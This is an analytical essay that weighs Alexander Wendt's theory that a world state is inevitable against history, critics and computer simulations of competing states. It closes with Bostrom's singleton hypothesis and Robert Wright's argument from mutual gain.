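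Rome is a partial test of Wendt's prediction about generous conquerors. By AD 212 it had extended citizenship across the empire, but the western half still collapsed in the fifth century. Wendt could reply that Rome had outsiders to fight and that its citizens were never equal before the law. His prediction about ungenerous conquerors has more support, since most large empires shrank within a few generations. But new conquerors often replaced the old ones, so a revolt against a world empire might restore anarchy without bringing mutual recognition closer.

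If two states are evenly matched, neither can win, so they keep preparing for war until they wear each other out and agree to recognize each other. Wendt offers this as a simplified account of the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. This outcome depends on war becoming more damaging over time. The two chiefdoms on Futuna, whose weapons did not become steadily more destructive, fought for more than 500 years without settling anything.

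The result is a *society of states*, a term that Wendt takes from the English-school theorist Hedley Bull. States accept one another's right to exist but may still fight limited wars for territory or other gains. These wars become more expensive as weapons improve, and they kill people who have little to gain from them. A soldier sent to move a border is not defending his own standing, as he would be if his country were fighting to exist. Wendt expects citizens to press their leaders to stop sending soldiers to fight such wars. He notes that this resembles the theory that democracies do not fight each other, but leaves open whether the pressure requires democracy. A society of states can also slide back into all-out war, as it did in the Second World War. Wendt expects it to recover because all-out war is even more expensive and gives nobody recognition.

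If states give up war altogether, they form a *world society*. Its members don't have to help a state that is attacked, though, and a revolution can bring an aggressive government to power at any time. Wendt uses an example with three states to explain the next step. A and B are at peace and save the cost of guarding their border. C then threatens B but not A. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B. States that think like a team should survive more often than those that don't.

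This is a good argument for neighbours, but it doesn't give A much reason to defend a country on another continent. Even neighbours may not act on it. Qi stood aside while Qin destroyed the other Chinese states, and a conqueror survived rather than a team. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland and Sweden did behave roughly as the example predicts, giving up their long-standing policy of staying out of alliances and joining NATO. But they joined an alliance against somebody, whereas *collective security* in Wendt's sense has to cover everyone.

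Wendt sees regional signs of collective security in NATO's survival after the Cold War and in the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

### The step Wendt calls the most difficult

Under collective security, states recognize everyone and defend one another instead of fighting. It is not obvious what more anyone could want, and Wendt calls the step from this stage to a world state the most difficult in his argument.

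Wendt finds the weakness of collective security in the powers that its members keep as sovereign states. A member can leave the arrangement and arm for an attack, and nobody has the right to stop it. It can also decide on its own that certain foreigners have lost their protection. Even if it promises never to do this and keeps the promise for a long time, the foreigners remain exposed to a change of policy. Wendt does not use the usual realist objection that collective security fails when it is most needed because each member hopes the others will do the fighting. Such a failure would lead back to rivalry rather than on to a world state, and he thinks states that had come this far would be less selfish.

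Canada shows that one country's exposure to another's power is real. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, a lecture at Hiram College in Ohio, Wendt (2015) asked by what right Americans should keep the final authority to kill Canadians. Within ten years, Donald Trump was calling for Canada to become the fifty-first state and threatening to use "economic force" to bring it about. Canadians reacted by rallying around their own sovereignty rather than asking for an authority above both countries.

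An arrangement that leaves people exposed could collapse as easily as it could become more binding, so Wendt needs reasons to expect progress. He thinks the memory of earlier wars would make going back unattractive, as it did when European countries began to integrate. He also thinks that states that already defend one another would find it hard to justify keeping that duty voluntary, since their only reason would be to stay free to change their minds. Above all, he argues that recognition which depends on someone's goodwill is charity, and that it becomes a right only when an authority can enforce it.

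But a government could fully intend to defend its neighbours and still want to keep that duty voluntary because it distrusted a world authority it did not control. The argument about charity also comes close to settling the matter by definition. If only enforceable recognition is genuine, collective security is incomplete, but people who live under it may not feel that anything is missing. The Nordic countries have not fought each other since 1814, and they have become more separate politically in that time, with Norway leaving its union with Sweden in 1905 and Iceland leaving its union with Denmark in 1944.

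Some leagues of sovereign states have become federal states. The thirteen American states formed a league in 1781 and accepted a binding federal government in 1789. The Swiss cantons did much the same in 1848, after a short civil war. These are the best precedents for Wendt, but both leagues had powerful foreign neighbours to worry about, and a league of the whole world would have none.

### What the great powers would gain

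Small states have little to lose by joining a world state, because stronger states can already coerce them. Great powers have much more to lose, because they can now protect their wealth with immigration controls and treat weaker states largely as they please. They enjoy the material benefits of recognition without having to recognize weaker states in return.

Wendt answers that these advantages will not last, because people and small states will keep demanding recognition and increasingly destructive weapons will spread to them. His examples in 2003 were North Korea and al-Qaeda. He adds that small and middle powers might merge into new great powers and start arms races with the old ones. He thinks a rational great power would eventually rather join a world state than face more and more enemies with a grievance.

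Since 2003 the most destructive weapons have spread slowly. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and no other country has openly acquired nuclear weapons since. Cheaper weapons have spread faster. From late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen used drones and missiles to disrupt shipping in the Red Sea, despite American and British air strikes. The weak can therefore hurt the strong more than before, as Wendt expected. But great powers have responded with sanctions, missile defences and bombing, including Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and none has offered to put its forces under a common authority.

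Even a faster spread of nuclear weapons might not help the argument much. A bomb that lets a weak state threaten a great power also protects the weak state from invasion. North Korea needs a world authority less than it did before its first nuclear test in 2006. So even if the spread of weapons gives great powers a reason to join a world state, it weakens other states' reason to join. Mergers among smaller powers have a similar drawback, because the new great powers would have as much to lose by joining as the old ones.

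By 2015 Wendt had a different answer. He conceded that nobody could force the United States to join a world state, and returned to the example of the master who gets no satisfaction from forced acknowledgement. He argued that if Americans want others to recognize them freely, they will have to make themselves vulnerable by joining.

Wendt has added a moral argument, which he now considers essential to explaining why a world state will form. Liberals believe that everyone has the same basic rights, and democrats believe that power should answer to the people it affects. Yet a sovereign state can keep foreigners out because of where they were born and can kill them in war without answering to them. Nor can a people justify its boundaries democratically, because somebody must first decide who may vote on them. Wendt assumes that liberal democracy will spread worldwide, and he thinks people who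 believe in it will eventually find separate sovereignty impossible to defend.

China and Russia are not liberal democracies, so their governments do not face this contradiction. Countries that do face it may tolerate it for a long time. The United States, for example, declared all men equal in 1776 but kept slavery until 1865. Slaveholders could also get recognition from one another without giving anything up, as great powers can today. Wendt describes the final step as a choice between two American identities, which makes it harder to answer Shannon's objection that people could choose to prevent a world state.

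### Despotism, nationalism and the missing outsider

In reply to Kant's fear of despotism, Wendt argues that a world state could be despotic if it had a legitimate monopoly of force but did not treat people as equals, and that such a state would not last for that reason. A world state based on equal recognition probably would not be despotic. Its government would be very far from each voter, but Wendt points out that India is a democracy with more than a billion people and hundreds of languages. He adds that anarchy is already a kind of despotism over foreigners. The Iraqis whom American forces killed, for example, had no way to hold the United States to account.

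Wendt's point about foreigners is strong. His claim that a despotic world state would fall is weaker, because it assumes that the state's subjects could overthrow it. Rebels have often had help from abroad, as the American colonists had from France, but rebels against a world state would have no foreign power to help them. Citizens' rights would also depend on whoever commanded the world state's forces, since no higher authority could enforce those rights against the commanders. Constitutional checks could reduce the danger, but sovereign states can have them too, and Wendt does not accept them as enough in that case.

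Wendt's reply about nationalism is the most original of the three. In 1945, he says, most people lived in empires that did not recognize them as full subjects. They struggled for recognition and got it in the form of their own states, which can now consent to a higher authority. He therefore thinks a world state has to embrace nationalism, because a larger identity is stable only if it recognizes the differences within it.

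Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania fit this pattern well. The Soviet Union had absorbed them by force, and after regaining their independence in 1991 they chose to join both NATO and the European Union in 2004. Former colonies in Africa and Asia fit less well. They have joined many international organizations, but most have kept firm control of their own armies for more than sixty years. Wendt could say they need more time. But if mergers and break-ups both count in his favour, we can't test his theory by counting states. What newly independent states do next is a better test, and so far the results are mixed.

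The last objection is that a world state would have no outsiders. Citizens usually define themselves partly by contrast with foreigners, and by Wendt's own account every subject needs recognition from somebody else. He answers that the world state and its citizens and member countries would recognize each other, as happens within states now. He adds that it could define itself against the anarchy of the past, as Germany defines itself partly against the Nazi state. But Germany also has neighbours to contrast itself with, and the memory of anarchy would have to stay strong long after everyone who had lived under it had died.

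### Whether Hegel's account points to rivalry

Hegel expected separate states to continue, and some critics think he had better reasons than Wendt allows. In *Freedom, the State, and War*, the political theorist Shinkyu Lee starts from Hegel's view that freedom becomes real only within particular institutions. People make endless claims to rights and welfare, and a constitution determines how those claims fit together. Citizens who find their interests reflected in the result become attached to that state. A community without boundaries would be too loose to reflect anyone's interests in this way.

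On Lee's reading, a state's success at home can make it more aggressive abroad. The better it reconciles its citizens, the stronger its sense of itself becomes, and the more readily it sees its honour as injured. Even well-ordered states would therefore fight wars, and not only in self-defence. Lee also rejects Wendt's comparison between states and individuals, because a state can meet its main needs internally. If so, the struggle for recognition that unites individuals in a state would not unite states in a world state.

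*A Hegelian realist constructivist account of war, identity, and state formation* also calls Wendt's conclusion "non-Hegelian". In its reading of Hegel, war helps to create national unity, but a world state could never fight a foreign war. Hegel might have expected the European Union to build a common identity by fighting foreign wars, and the lack of such wars may explain why its people do not feel especially European.

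Wendt openly departs from Hegel, so showing that Hegel would have disagreed does not refute his argument. The evidence since Hegel's time does not clearly favour Wendt or Lee. Democracies reconcile their citizens about as well as any states have, and they almost never fight each other, which counts against Lee's reading of what such states will do. But they have remained sovereign, which counts against Wendt.

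Hoseason (2021), in *Recognition, multiplicity and the elusive international*, finds a similar split among theorists of recognition. Some emphasize ties of recognition that cross borders, while others regard sovereignty as an inevitable source of misrecognition. Hoseason thinks both tendencies exist side by side. If so, the world as a whole may not be at any one stage, since a government can go on treating some countries as members of a security community and others as enemies.

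### Whether people would want a world state

In *What's Wrong With a World State* (2015), the political scientist Timothy Burns replied to Wendt's lecture at Hiram College. He said that the evidence did not support inevitability, but he mostly argued that a world state would be bad. People learn courage, honesty and devotion, he argued, from families, religions and nations that make demands on them. In his view, a state that existed to guarantee everyone equal recognition would treat such communities as a threat and eventually police private opinion, and any differences that survived would be trivial. He also criticised Wendt for ignoring Hegel's belief that war renews people morally.

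Wendt has an answer to part of this. The policing Burns fears mostly concerns respect in private life, whereas Wendt's argument is about legal standing. His world state could also leave education and culture to its member countries.

Burns's speech still matters for the forecast, because Wendt now relies on people coming to see a world state as morally necessary. Many people share Burns's attachment to their nation, and some would find a world state repellent however limited its powers. Wendt could not easily dismiss their resistance, because it would itself be a demand that others recognize their group's independence.

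### The 100-year guess and what could refute the theory

In his January 2003 manuscript, Wendt guessed that a world state would form within 100 years. He changed this to "100–200(?) years" in the article published that December, and gave the same range in 2015.

In the 2015 lecture, Wendt said that major war between states was now almost impossible and that people considered trying to conquer another state completely illegitimate. He also saw a tendency for great powers to seek UN authorization before using force. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014. It launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and declared four more regions part of Russia that September. In January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela without UN authorization and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro.

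The rule against conquest has not disappeared. In October 2022, 143 members of the UN General Assembly voted to condemn Russia's annexations in Ukraine, and only five, including Russia, voted against. But Russia could veto any action by the Security Council, and no coalition sent armies to drive it out. A coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The case supports Wendt's view that unaccountable violence by great powers is the main threat to any order short of a world state, but it doesn't suggest that the threat is shrinking.

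Russia also claimed that the UN Charter permitted its invasion. States can therefore accept the same law and still disagree violently about what it requires. Wendt says little about such disagreements, although a world state would have to settle them before it could enforce anything.

Twenty-three years into the forecast, the world is no more clearly headed toward a common authority over force than it was in 2003. The original guess of about 2103 therefore looks poor. Less than an eighth of the longer range, which runs to about 2203, has passed, so it is too early to say much about it.

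None of these events could refute the theory itself, because Wendt holds that two steps forward will eventually balance any step back, and no observations can contradict "eventually" without a deadline. His conclusion also depends less on this claim than it seems to. Suppose that the world moves up or down one stage at a time, stays put when it would fall below the lowest stage, and never leaves the world state once it gets there. A society of states will then take about eight moves on average to become a world state if two-thirds of the moves are forward, and 75 if two-thirds are backward. It is certain to get there in both cases, because sooner or later it will have a long enough run of forward moves.

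The certainty comes from assuming that the final step is always possible and that nobody can undo it. If the final step were impossible, the world could move among the first four stages forever, and history so far would look much the same.

The final step is therefore the part most worth testing, and the best evidence would come from countries that have long recognized and defended one another. Most NATO members have done so for decades, and none has given up the right to leave or to decide for itself when to fight. If some of them put their armies under an authority they could not leave, Wendt's most difficult step would look much more plausible. If they spend another century at peace as sovereign allies, he could still say the step was coming, but he would have to explain why an arrangement he considers unstable had lasted so long.

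## Whether a theory of end states can show that an outcome is inevitable

Wendt defends the word "inevitable" with a *teleological explanation*, which explains a process by the end state it is heading towards. Most social scientists think such explanations are unscientific and, Wendt remarks, treat the word "teleological" as a decisive criticism in itself. He therefore defends the method before using it.

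### Four kinds of cause

Aristotelians distinguish four kinds of cause, which Wendt illustrates with the building of a house. The *efficient* cause is the work of the builders, which comes first and produces the house. The *material* cause is the bricks and mortar, and the *formal* cause is the blueprint that gives them their shape. The *final* cause is the purpose for which people build the house. Modern social science mostly recognizes only efficient causes, but Wendt thinks a complete explanation needs all four.

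Nobody is building the international system to a plan, as builders do with a house, so Wendt allows for processes that head towards an end without anyone intending it. People and states have purposes in his theory, but the system as a whole, which he models on a growing embryo, doesn't need one.

This teleology is more ambitious than the kind some philosophers find in evolution. A biologist can explain a zebra's stripes by saying that camouflage helped its ancestors survive, which is fairly close to ordinary cause and effect. Wendt wants to explain how a single system matures, which requires knowing what it will mature into.

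### How a system could have a destination

Wendt starts from *self-organization*, in which order arises when many parts follow local rules without central coordination. One of his examples is a model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. In the model, the families in an all-white neighbourhood differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. A few leave when the first black family arrives, more leave after the second, and so on. The neighbourhood can end up entirely black even though almost none of the white families objected to living in a mixed one.

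*Boundary conditions* are limits that a system as a whole places on what its parts can do. An organism's DNA is one example, and anarchy among states is another. The realist Kenneth Waltz argued that anarchy eliminates states that fail to balance against threats, so balancing continues whatever individual governments intend. Many different decisions can produce the same overall pattern, which is why Wendt thinks he can predict the end state without predicting the steps that lead to it.

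On this account, a system keeps changing as long as it is unstable. When the behaviour of the parts threatens the whole, new rules develop to restrain them. Those rules may cause new problems, which lead to further rules, until the system reaches an arrangement that nothing inside it disturbs. Wendt's five stages follow this pattern.

An *attractor* is a state or pattern that a system moves towards and then tends to stay in. A marble released inside a bowl will settle at the bottom, though it may rest in a dent in the side until something shakes it loose. Wendt regards every stage before the world state as like that dent.

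Wendt denies that the future causes anything, although his theory can sound as if a future world state were pulling the present towards it. The marble rolls because of gravity and the shape of the bowl, both of which exist now. In his theory, the boundary conditions have the same role as the shape of the bowl.

That is a good answer, but it makes the outcome inevitable only if present conditions last or change predictably, and leave no alternative. Wendt faults extrapolation for assuming that conditions will last, but he has to assume that people will keep desiring recognition and that anarchy will keep tending to make war more destructive.

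The method also doesn't determine what the end state is. Wendt says that Waltz's theory, like his own, implies that anarchy has a single stable end state. But Waltz's end state is a balance of power among separate states, in which anarchy continues, while Wendt's is a world state. Choosing between them therefore depends on Wendt's argument about recognition.

### A resting point or a cycle

Wendt lists four types of attractor, and a system comes to rest only at a *fixed point*, like the bottom of the bowl. A system with a *periodic* attractor repeats the same cycle, like a clock's pendulum. A *quasi-periodic* system combines rhythms that never quite line up, so it never repeats exactly. A *chaotic* system stays within limits but never repeats, and a tiny difference at the start can completely change its later course, as with the weather.

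China has alternated between unity and division for more than two thousand years, which looks more like a cycle than an end state. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematics to history, lists one model that treats the sequence of Chinese dynasties as chaotic.

Wendt asks why anarchy and world states would not alternate forever. He answers partly that a world state could stop secession by force, though he admits that force has not kept all existing states together. He therefore relies mostly on equal recognition, which would remove the main motive for seceding. An outside shock might still break up a world state for a time, but he expects it would form again. In his view, a world state would fail to be an end state only if something inside it made its collapse necessary.

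That standard is too easy to meet. World states could break up repeatedly without any particular collapse being necessary, because a small chance of collapse each year is enough. Suppose the world is always either divided or united. Each year, a divided world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of uniting, and a united world has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking up.

Unification is then certain to happen eventually, with a 63 percent chance that it happens within 1,000 years and an over 99 percent chance within 5,000. But each world state lasts only 200 years on average, about as long as Wilkinson's universal empires did, and the next one forms an average of 1,000 years after the last one ends. The world is therefore united for 200 years out of every 1,200, or one-sixth of the time.

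If u is the yearly chance of uniting and b the yearly chance of breaking up, the long-run share of time in which the world is united is

u / (u + b)

Keeping u at 1 in 1,000 and changing b gives very different futures:

| Yearly chance of break-up | Average life of a world state | Share of time united |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 200 years | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 91% |
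| None | Permanent | 100% once it forms |

Unification is certain to happen in every row, but it is permanent only in the last. Wendt therefore needs two separate claims, that a world state will happen at some time and that it will last. Albert, Harste and colleagues (2012) ask in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the future of the world state, whether a world state might be only a temporary phase in human history. Wendt can say that equal recognition would make b very small, but nobody can estimate b because no world state has been observed.

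Even the claim that the world will eventually unite depends on u, the yearly chance of unification, not shrinking too quickly. If u starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every 500 years, the chance that the world ever unites is only about 51 percent.

A world state might also create the conditions for its own collapse. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state whose factions choose between accepting the political order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. The state could withstand a little dissatisfaction, but it could collapse suddenly once enough political inequality had built up. It was least stable when its leaders were most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise data, so they checked the model by varying its assumptions. Their result supports Wendt's view that an unequal world state would not last, but it also suggests that an equal one could fail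 if its leaders used their power to make it less equal.

### Many embryos and one world

We can be confident that a healthy kitten will become a cat because people have watched many kittens do so. Biologists also know a great deal about how genes guide development, and every kitten has parents that completed the same process. We know of no earlier world system that completed its development, and nobody has seen the current one reach an end state. Wendt says a teleological explanation needs evidence that a system consistently develops towards the same end state, and he accepts that we can't yet observe this for the world.

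Isolated islands are probably the closest we can get to additional cases, since each was once almost a world of its own. Kamehameha I had united the Hawaiian islands by 1810, but with the help of European guns and advisers. On Futuna, the two chiefdoms never united. A few small islands are weak evidence about a planet with nuclear weapons, but unlike embryos, they don't all develop towards the same end state.

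The first of the three kinds of evidence Wendt proposed is the long historical record, for which he relies on Carneiro's counts of polities. He calls the decline in their number striking and thinks it is initial evidence of some kind of development. Even if we set aside the difficulties with the counts and Popper's warning about trends, we can't infer from a decline whether the system has a fixed point. Someone who measured the temperature only from dawn until noon would see a steady rise and might never suspect a daily cycle.

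Another test is the history of existing states. Wendt regards them as local end states within their regions, and expects the same logic to explain at least part of how they formed. This is a better test because there are many cases, but the results are mixed. South America has been divided among about ten independent states since the 1830s, apart from a brief union of Peru and Bolivia and the later independence of Guyana and Suriname. Wars have moved borders there, but the continent hasn't come close to forming a single state.

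Where larger states did form, recognition was often not the main reason. *Growing Sovereignty* (Cederman and Girardin 2005) describes how European kings expanded by conquest, then replaced the local lords through whom they had ruled with their own governors and tax collectors, and suppressed private armies. Louis XIII of France built fortresses on the frontiers and tore down those in the interior. This explains how a ruler gets a monopoly of force, but it has little to do with people recognizing each other as equals. Wendt could reply that equal citizenship came later and made these states endure. In France it did come later, with the Revolution.

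Accidents of technology also seem to matter. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) simulated large states in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. To match the historical record, he had to add particular advances in farming and warfare at particular times and places. This makes the record harder to explain by the structure of the system alone, though it doesn't refute Wendt, who allows the route to a world state to depend on accidents.

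### Simulations of competing states

The last kind of evidence Wendt cites is computer simulation by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman. Cederman's book *Emergent Actors* (1997) describes an artificial world of small states on a 20-by-20 grid. Some states are predators, and the others are content with what they have. Each state receives a random amount of resources every round. Predators attack a neighbour if they have a large enough overall advantage, and conquer it if they are also strong enough locally. Cederman could run the simulation thousands of times and see how changing a rule affected the outcome.

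The main finding of Cederman's simulation was that defensive alliances, and conditions that favour the defender, could help a single empire take over. This was surprising because realists usually expect both to keep a system of states stable. Lazer explained in a 2001 review that they slowed the growth of every predatory state, so if one did become large enough, it had no strong rivals to stop it. If this applies to the real world, a balance of power could hold for a long time and then suddenly give way to unification.

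Lazer doubted that the simulation would apply to a world that already consists of a few great powers. It also left out physical geography and ethnic divisions, which have limited the growth of real states. Cederman himself warned against "exaggerated confidence" in how robust the results were.

*Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfidence in war, runs a simple conquest model under a wider range of settings. The simulations started with 10, 50 or 100 states on grids of different sizes, and in most cases only one state was left at the end. But each run stopped as soon as one state remained, so the simulations can't show whether that state would have lasted.

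Conquest can also stall before only one state is left. In one run of a later version of Cederman's model, 900 states had shrunk to 66 after 500 rounds. New technology that favoured attackers then spread among them, and six states remained after 10,000 rounds, in a fairly stable balance of power that could still break down. According to Cederman and Girardin, only some versions of the model include secession. The others leave out one of the main ways real empires have broken up.

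*Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* adds secession to a model based on Carneiro's theory of warfare. The model starts with 37, 61 or 91 independent villages. Each year, the leading village of every polity decides whether to attack its weakest neighbour, and the villages directly under it decide whether to rebel. When a paramount chief dies, some subordinate villages may become independent without a fight.

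Large polities formed within a century, but they kept collapsing and new ones replaced them. Even the ten most important complex chiefdoms in a run lasted less than 70 years on average. One polity occasionally absorbed every village, but only in runs where strength strongly determined who won. In those runs, a polity twice as strong as its opponent had 4 to 1 odds of winning, instead of 2 to 1. Total unification then lasted for at most 35 percent of the run.

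The result closely resembles the two-state example, in which unification happens but doesn't last. It comes from a model of chiefdoms, though, and modern governments are much better at surviving a leader's death. This seems to matter, because polities in the model lasted much longer when chiefs stayed in power longer. A world state with an accepted way of choosing new leaders might therefore last longer than these chiefdoms.

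Mathematical models that don't simulate individual battles can also produce domination by one state without making it permanent. Levine and Modica found in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* that conflict tends to lead to this when outsiders have little influence. In a simple version of their model, the dominant states taxed too heavily and overpaid their officials, and were most likely to fall to fanatical groups that cared only about maximizing power. Such a group could also arise among the citizens of a world state.

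These models are mostly about conquest, so they test Carneiro's explanation more than Wendt's. Wendt acknowledges that Cederman's work does not include the struggle for recognition. *Modeling the Democratic Peace as a Kantian Selection Process* (Cederman 2001) comes closer to Wendt's theory. In that simulation, democracies identify one another, form alliances and defend each other collectively, and cooperation among them can grow. But they remain separate states, so the simulation supports Wendt's path only as far as collective security and does not test the final transfer of sovereignty.

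### Whether people could refuse

Wendt helped found *constructivism*, the school of international relations that explains world politics largely by shared ideas and identities. Constructivists usually conclude that people can change the system by changing those ideas. Wendt wrote in 1992 that "anarchy is what states make of it". In 2005, Shannon accused him of abandoning this approach.

Shannon objects that the theory relies on human agency but also neglects it. In the theory, people have to struggle for recognition for anything to happen, yet nothing they do can change how the struggle ends. Shannon thinks that structures shape what people want, but that people can also change the structures, so history may move forwards or backwards. He accepts that a world state is possible, but thinks that calling it inevitable distracts from the more useful question of what people would have to do to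 create one.

Wendt had already argued in his article that people can choose among many routes to a world state and are responsible for what happens along the way. In a world state, they would lose the freedom to make war on their own but could do things together that are impossible under anarchy. In his reply to Shannon, he added that teleological thinking makes people aware that their everyday actions either contribute to the end state or don't, and that it gives them hope and the belief that humanity can decide its own fate, as individuals can.

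Wendt is right that free choice doesn't make prediction impossible. Nobody has to marry, but statisticians can predict fairly well how many weddings a large country will have next year, because millions of separate decisions average out. The final step to a world state would depend on too few decisions to average out, since a single great power could block it by refusing.

Wendt's reply also doesn't fully answer Shannon. If humanity can decide its own fate, it can presumably decide to remain divided. Wendt would say that it could not stick to that decision for ever, because the desire for recognition would keep undermining it. But that is the claim in dispute, and the teleological method adds no evidence for it.

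### Patomäki's alternative

The Finnish political scientist Heikki Patomäki thinks that history may have a direction but no guaranteed destination. In a summary of his book *World Statehood* for Democracy Without Borders, he argues that world statehood is a matter of degree, since the world can acquire some functions of a state without others. A global tax on greenhouse gases or a world parliament would each be a step toward world statehood. Such steps depend on political action, and he discusses a world political party as one way to organize it.

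Patomäki also describes forces that push the other way. For example, governments try to solve their economic problems by running trade surpluses, but they can't all run surpluses at once. The resulting uncertainty and inequality feed nationalism. Global warming and weapons of mass destruction are reasons for countries to cooperate, but they also make people insecure, which can make cooperation harder.

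He disagrees with Wendt most clearly about enforcement. He cites the history of modern federations as evidence that imposing common laws, especially by force, can make peace less likely. Albert and colleagues report that he believes a lasting world community is possible, but only if enough people come to see it as legitimate. He thinks arguments from security and economic need help only up to a point, after which they may become self-defeating.

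Patomäki treats both u and b in the two-state example as things that people can change. This fits the mixed record better than inevitability does and requires fewer assumptions. But it also makes his account harder to refute, because he can explain success by political action and failure by the forces against it. To make it a forecast, he would have to say how strong those forces are.

### The effects of believing it

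Wendt calls belief in an inevitable world state a "double-edged sword". Governments that believed in it would have a reason to help write the world constitution early, while they could still get good terms, and this could bring a world state sooner. But people might also use the belief to justify coercion, even war against those who refused to join. Wendt mentions Nazism and Bolshevism as movements whose worst excesses grew out of this kind of faith.

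The belief could also slow unification. Supporters might leave the work to others if they thought it would succeed without them, and opponents might arm themselves sooner if they expected to lose their independence. People can work for a world state without expecting one. Albert and colleagues report that the state theorist Bob Jessop considers an effective world state implausible but thinks that trying to create one may still do some good.

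Wendt's advice to governments depends on timing as well as inevitability. He admits that the advice makes sense only if the world state is close enough to matter for policy, and the theory gives no date. A country that gave up control of its forces a thousand years too early could be in serious danger.

Certainty is most dangerous when people are sure both that a world state will arrive and that it will be permanent. They might then think a terrible war worthwhile if it brought permanent peace a century sooner. The same war would be much harder to justify if the new state might break up after 200 years.

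## Bostrom's case that history tends towards a singleton

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he judged it "more likely true than not", a forecast that doesn't require history to have a fixed end state. The hypothesis has no deadline, so it would be true whether a singleton formed in 2100 or in the year 100,000. It would be false if humanity and its descendants died out first, or scattered so widely that no single agency could ever form.

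Its probability therefore depends on which comes sooner. Let s be the chance that a singleton forms in any given century, and x the chance that something rules one out for good. If both stay constant, the chance that a singleton ever forms is

s / (s + x)

With s at 2 percent and x at 1 percent, that is 67 percent. With x at 3 percent, it is 40 percent. Someone can therefore agree with Bostrom and still think a singleton is very unlikely this century. Critics also have to do more than show that the outcome is uncertain. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that none of the usual arguments for domination by a single AI system makes it certain, but Bostrom could accept that and still hold his view.

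Bostrom gives four reasons to think that history tends towards a singleton. Societies have organized themselves at higher and higher levels. Some global problems may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could give one actor a decisive lead. And a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable, though this is more a reason to think it would last than to expect one to form. We can check the first two reasons against history, but the last two depend mostly on future technology.

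### Wright's argument from mutual gain

Bostrom takes two sentences to describe a trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organizations and regional alliances, and he says that extrapolating it points to a singleton. His source is *Nonzero* (1999), a book by the American journalist Robert Wright.

Wright (2001) begins the book's introduction, *The Storm Before the Calm*, with a distinction from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both can gain or both can lose. The three Apollo 13 astronauts trying to bring their damaged spacecraft home had completely shared interests, while a merchant and a customer share only some.

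Wright thinks new technology creates chances for mutual gain among more people over longer distances. People may waste these chances by cheating or failing to coordinate, so they develop social structures that help them cooperate. The larger society then produces more technology, and the process repeats. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cosmic History of Globalization* (2001), a summary of a talk by Wright, gives the example of the Shoshone of North America, who hunted rabbits with large nets and had to divide the work.

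In this account, government grows along with trade. Wright (2003), in *Two Years Later, a Thousand Years Ago*, points out that the Roman Empire kept long trade routes safe and merchants in medieval German cities formed the Hanseatic League to fight off pirates and brigands. According to *The Long View*, a review of *Nonzero*, he considers it a law of history that systems of government expand to cover economic systems. Trade now covers the planet, so government should eventually cover it too.

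Bostrom calls a singleton humanity's "destiny", but says he means that it is extremely likely, not literally inevitable. A poppy seed is destined to become a poppy in the same sense, though some seeds get eaten instead.

Carneiro thought that larger societies formed because the losers of wars had to submit, whereas Wright thinks they formed mainly because people gained from belonging to them. Wright also gives war a role. According to the Carnegie Endowment summary, rivalry between societies encouraged cooperation within them, because their members had a common enemy. Humanity as a whole has no such enemy, so he looks to shared dangers, such as global warming and terrorism, to have the same effect.

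In his 2026 book *The God Test*, he adds AI to these dangers and calls for "a true global community". Bayesian Investor (2026), in a blog review of the book, finds some hope in the idea because outside threats often end tribal fights. Scialabba (2026) is more doubtful, because the case for nuclear disarmament was just as obvious 60 years ago. A reviewer in The New Republic objects that eighty years of nuclear danger have made people neither wiser nor more cooperative.

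That goes too far, because the nuclear danger has led countries to make agreements, some of them temporary, but not to create a common authority over the nuclear powers. Most countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

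### Whether international bodies continue the trend

People can often gain from cooperation without sharing a government, and Alesina and Spolaore argued that open trade even favours small countries. Wright himself says that governance need not take the form of a full state, citing the Hanseatic League. The League had no standing army, and its cities could often ignore its decisions. It lost ground to the growing territorial states around it and held its last general assembly in 1669.

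Technology can also help small groups against large ones. Wright describes how printing let scattered opponents of the Catholic Church find each other after 1517, and how the pope and the Habsburgs both lost some possessions in the wars that followed. He thinks the internet has a similar effect, so technology that expands trade can also weaken central authority.

The New Republic's reviewer also attacks Wright's biology, denying that evolution has a direction because bacteria and worms are still here and many complex species have died out. Wright could reply that he needs only the most complex forms to become more complex over time. But that isn't enough for a singleton. The largest political organization could keep growing while others stayed independent, just as whales evolved without eliminating bacteria. Independent villages did almost disappear, but Carneiro attributed this to conquest,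 not mutual gain.

The last few items on Bostrom's list also differ from the earlier ones because members of an international organization usually keep the right to go their own way. A village lost that right when it came under a chief, as did a city-state when it became part of a nation. In 2001 Wright cited the World Trade Organization and the European Union as signs of how far global cooperation could go. Froman (2025), a former chief American trade negotiator, wrote in *After the Trade War* that the WTO had "effectively ceased to function" because it was failing to negotiate, monitor or enforce its members' commitments. The EU has far more power over its members, but Britain was still able to leave.

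Bostrom's list therefore combines two trends. Political units that can compel their members have grown larger, but so far none has grown beyond the state. Agreements among states have also spread, and they could keep spreading for centuries without producing a single highest decision-maker.

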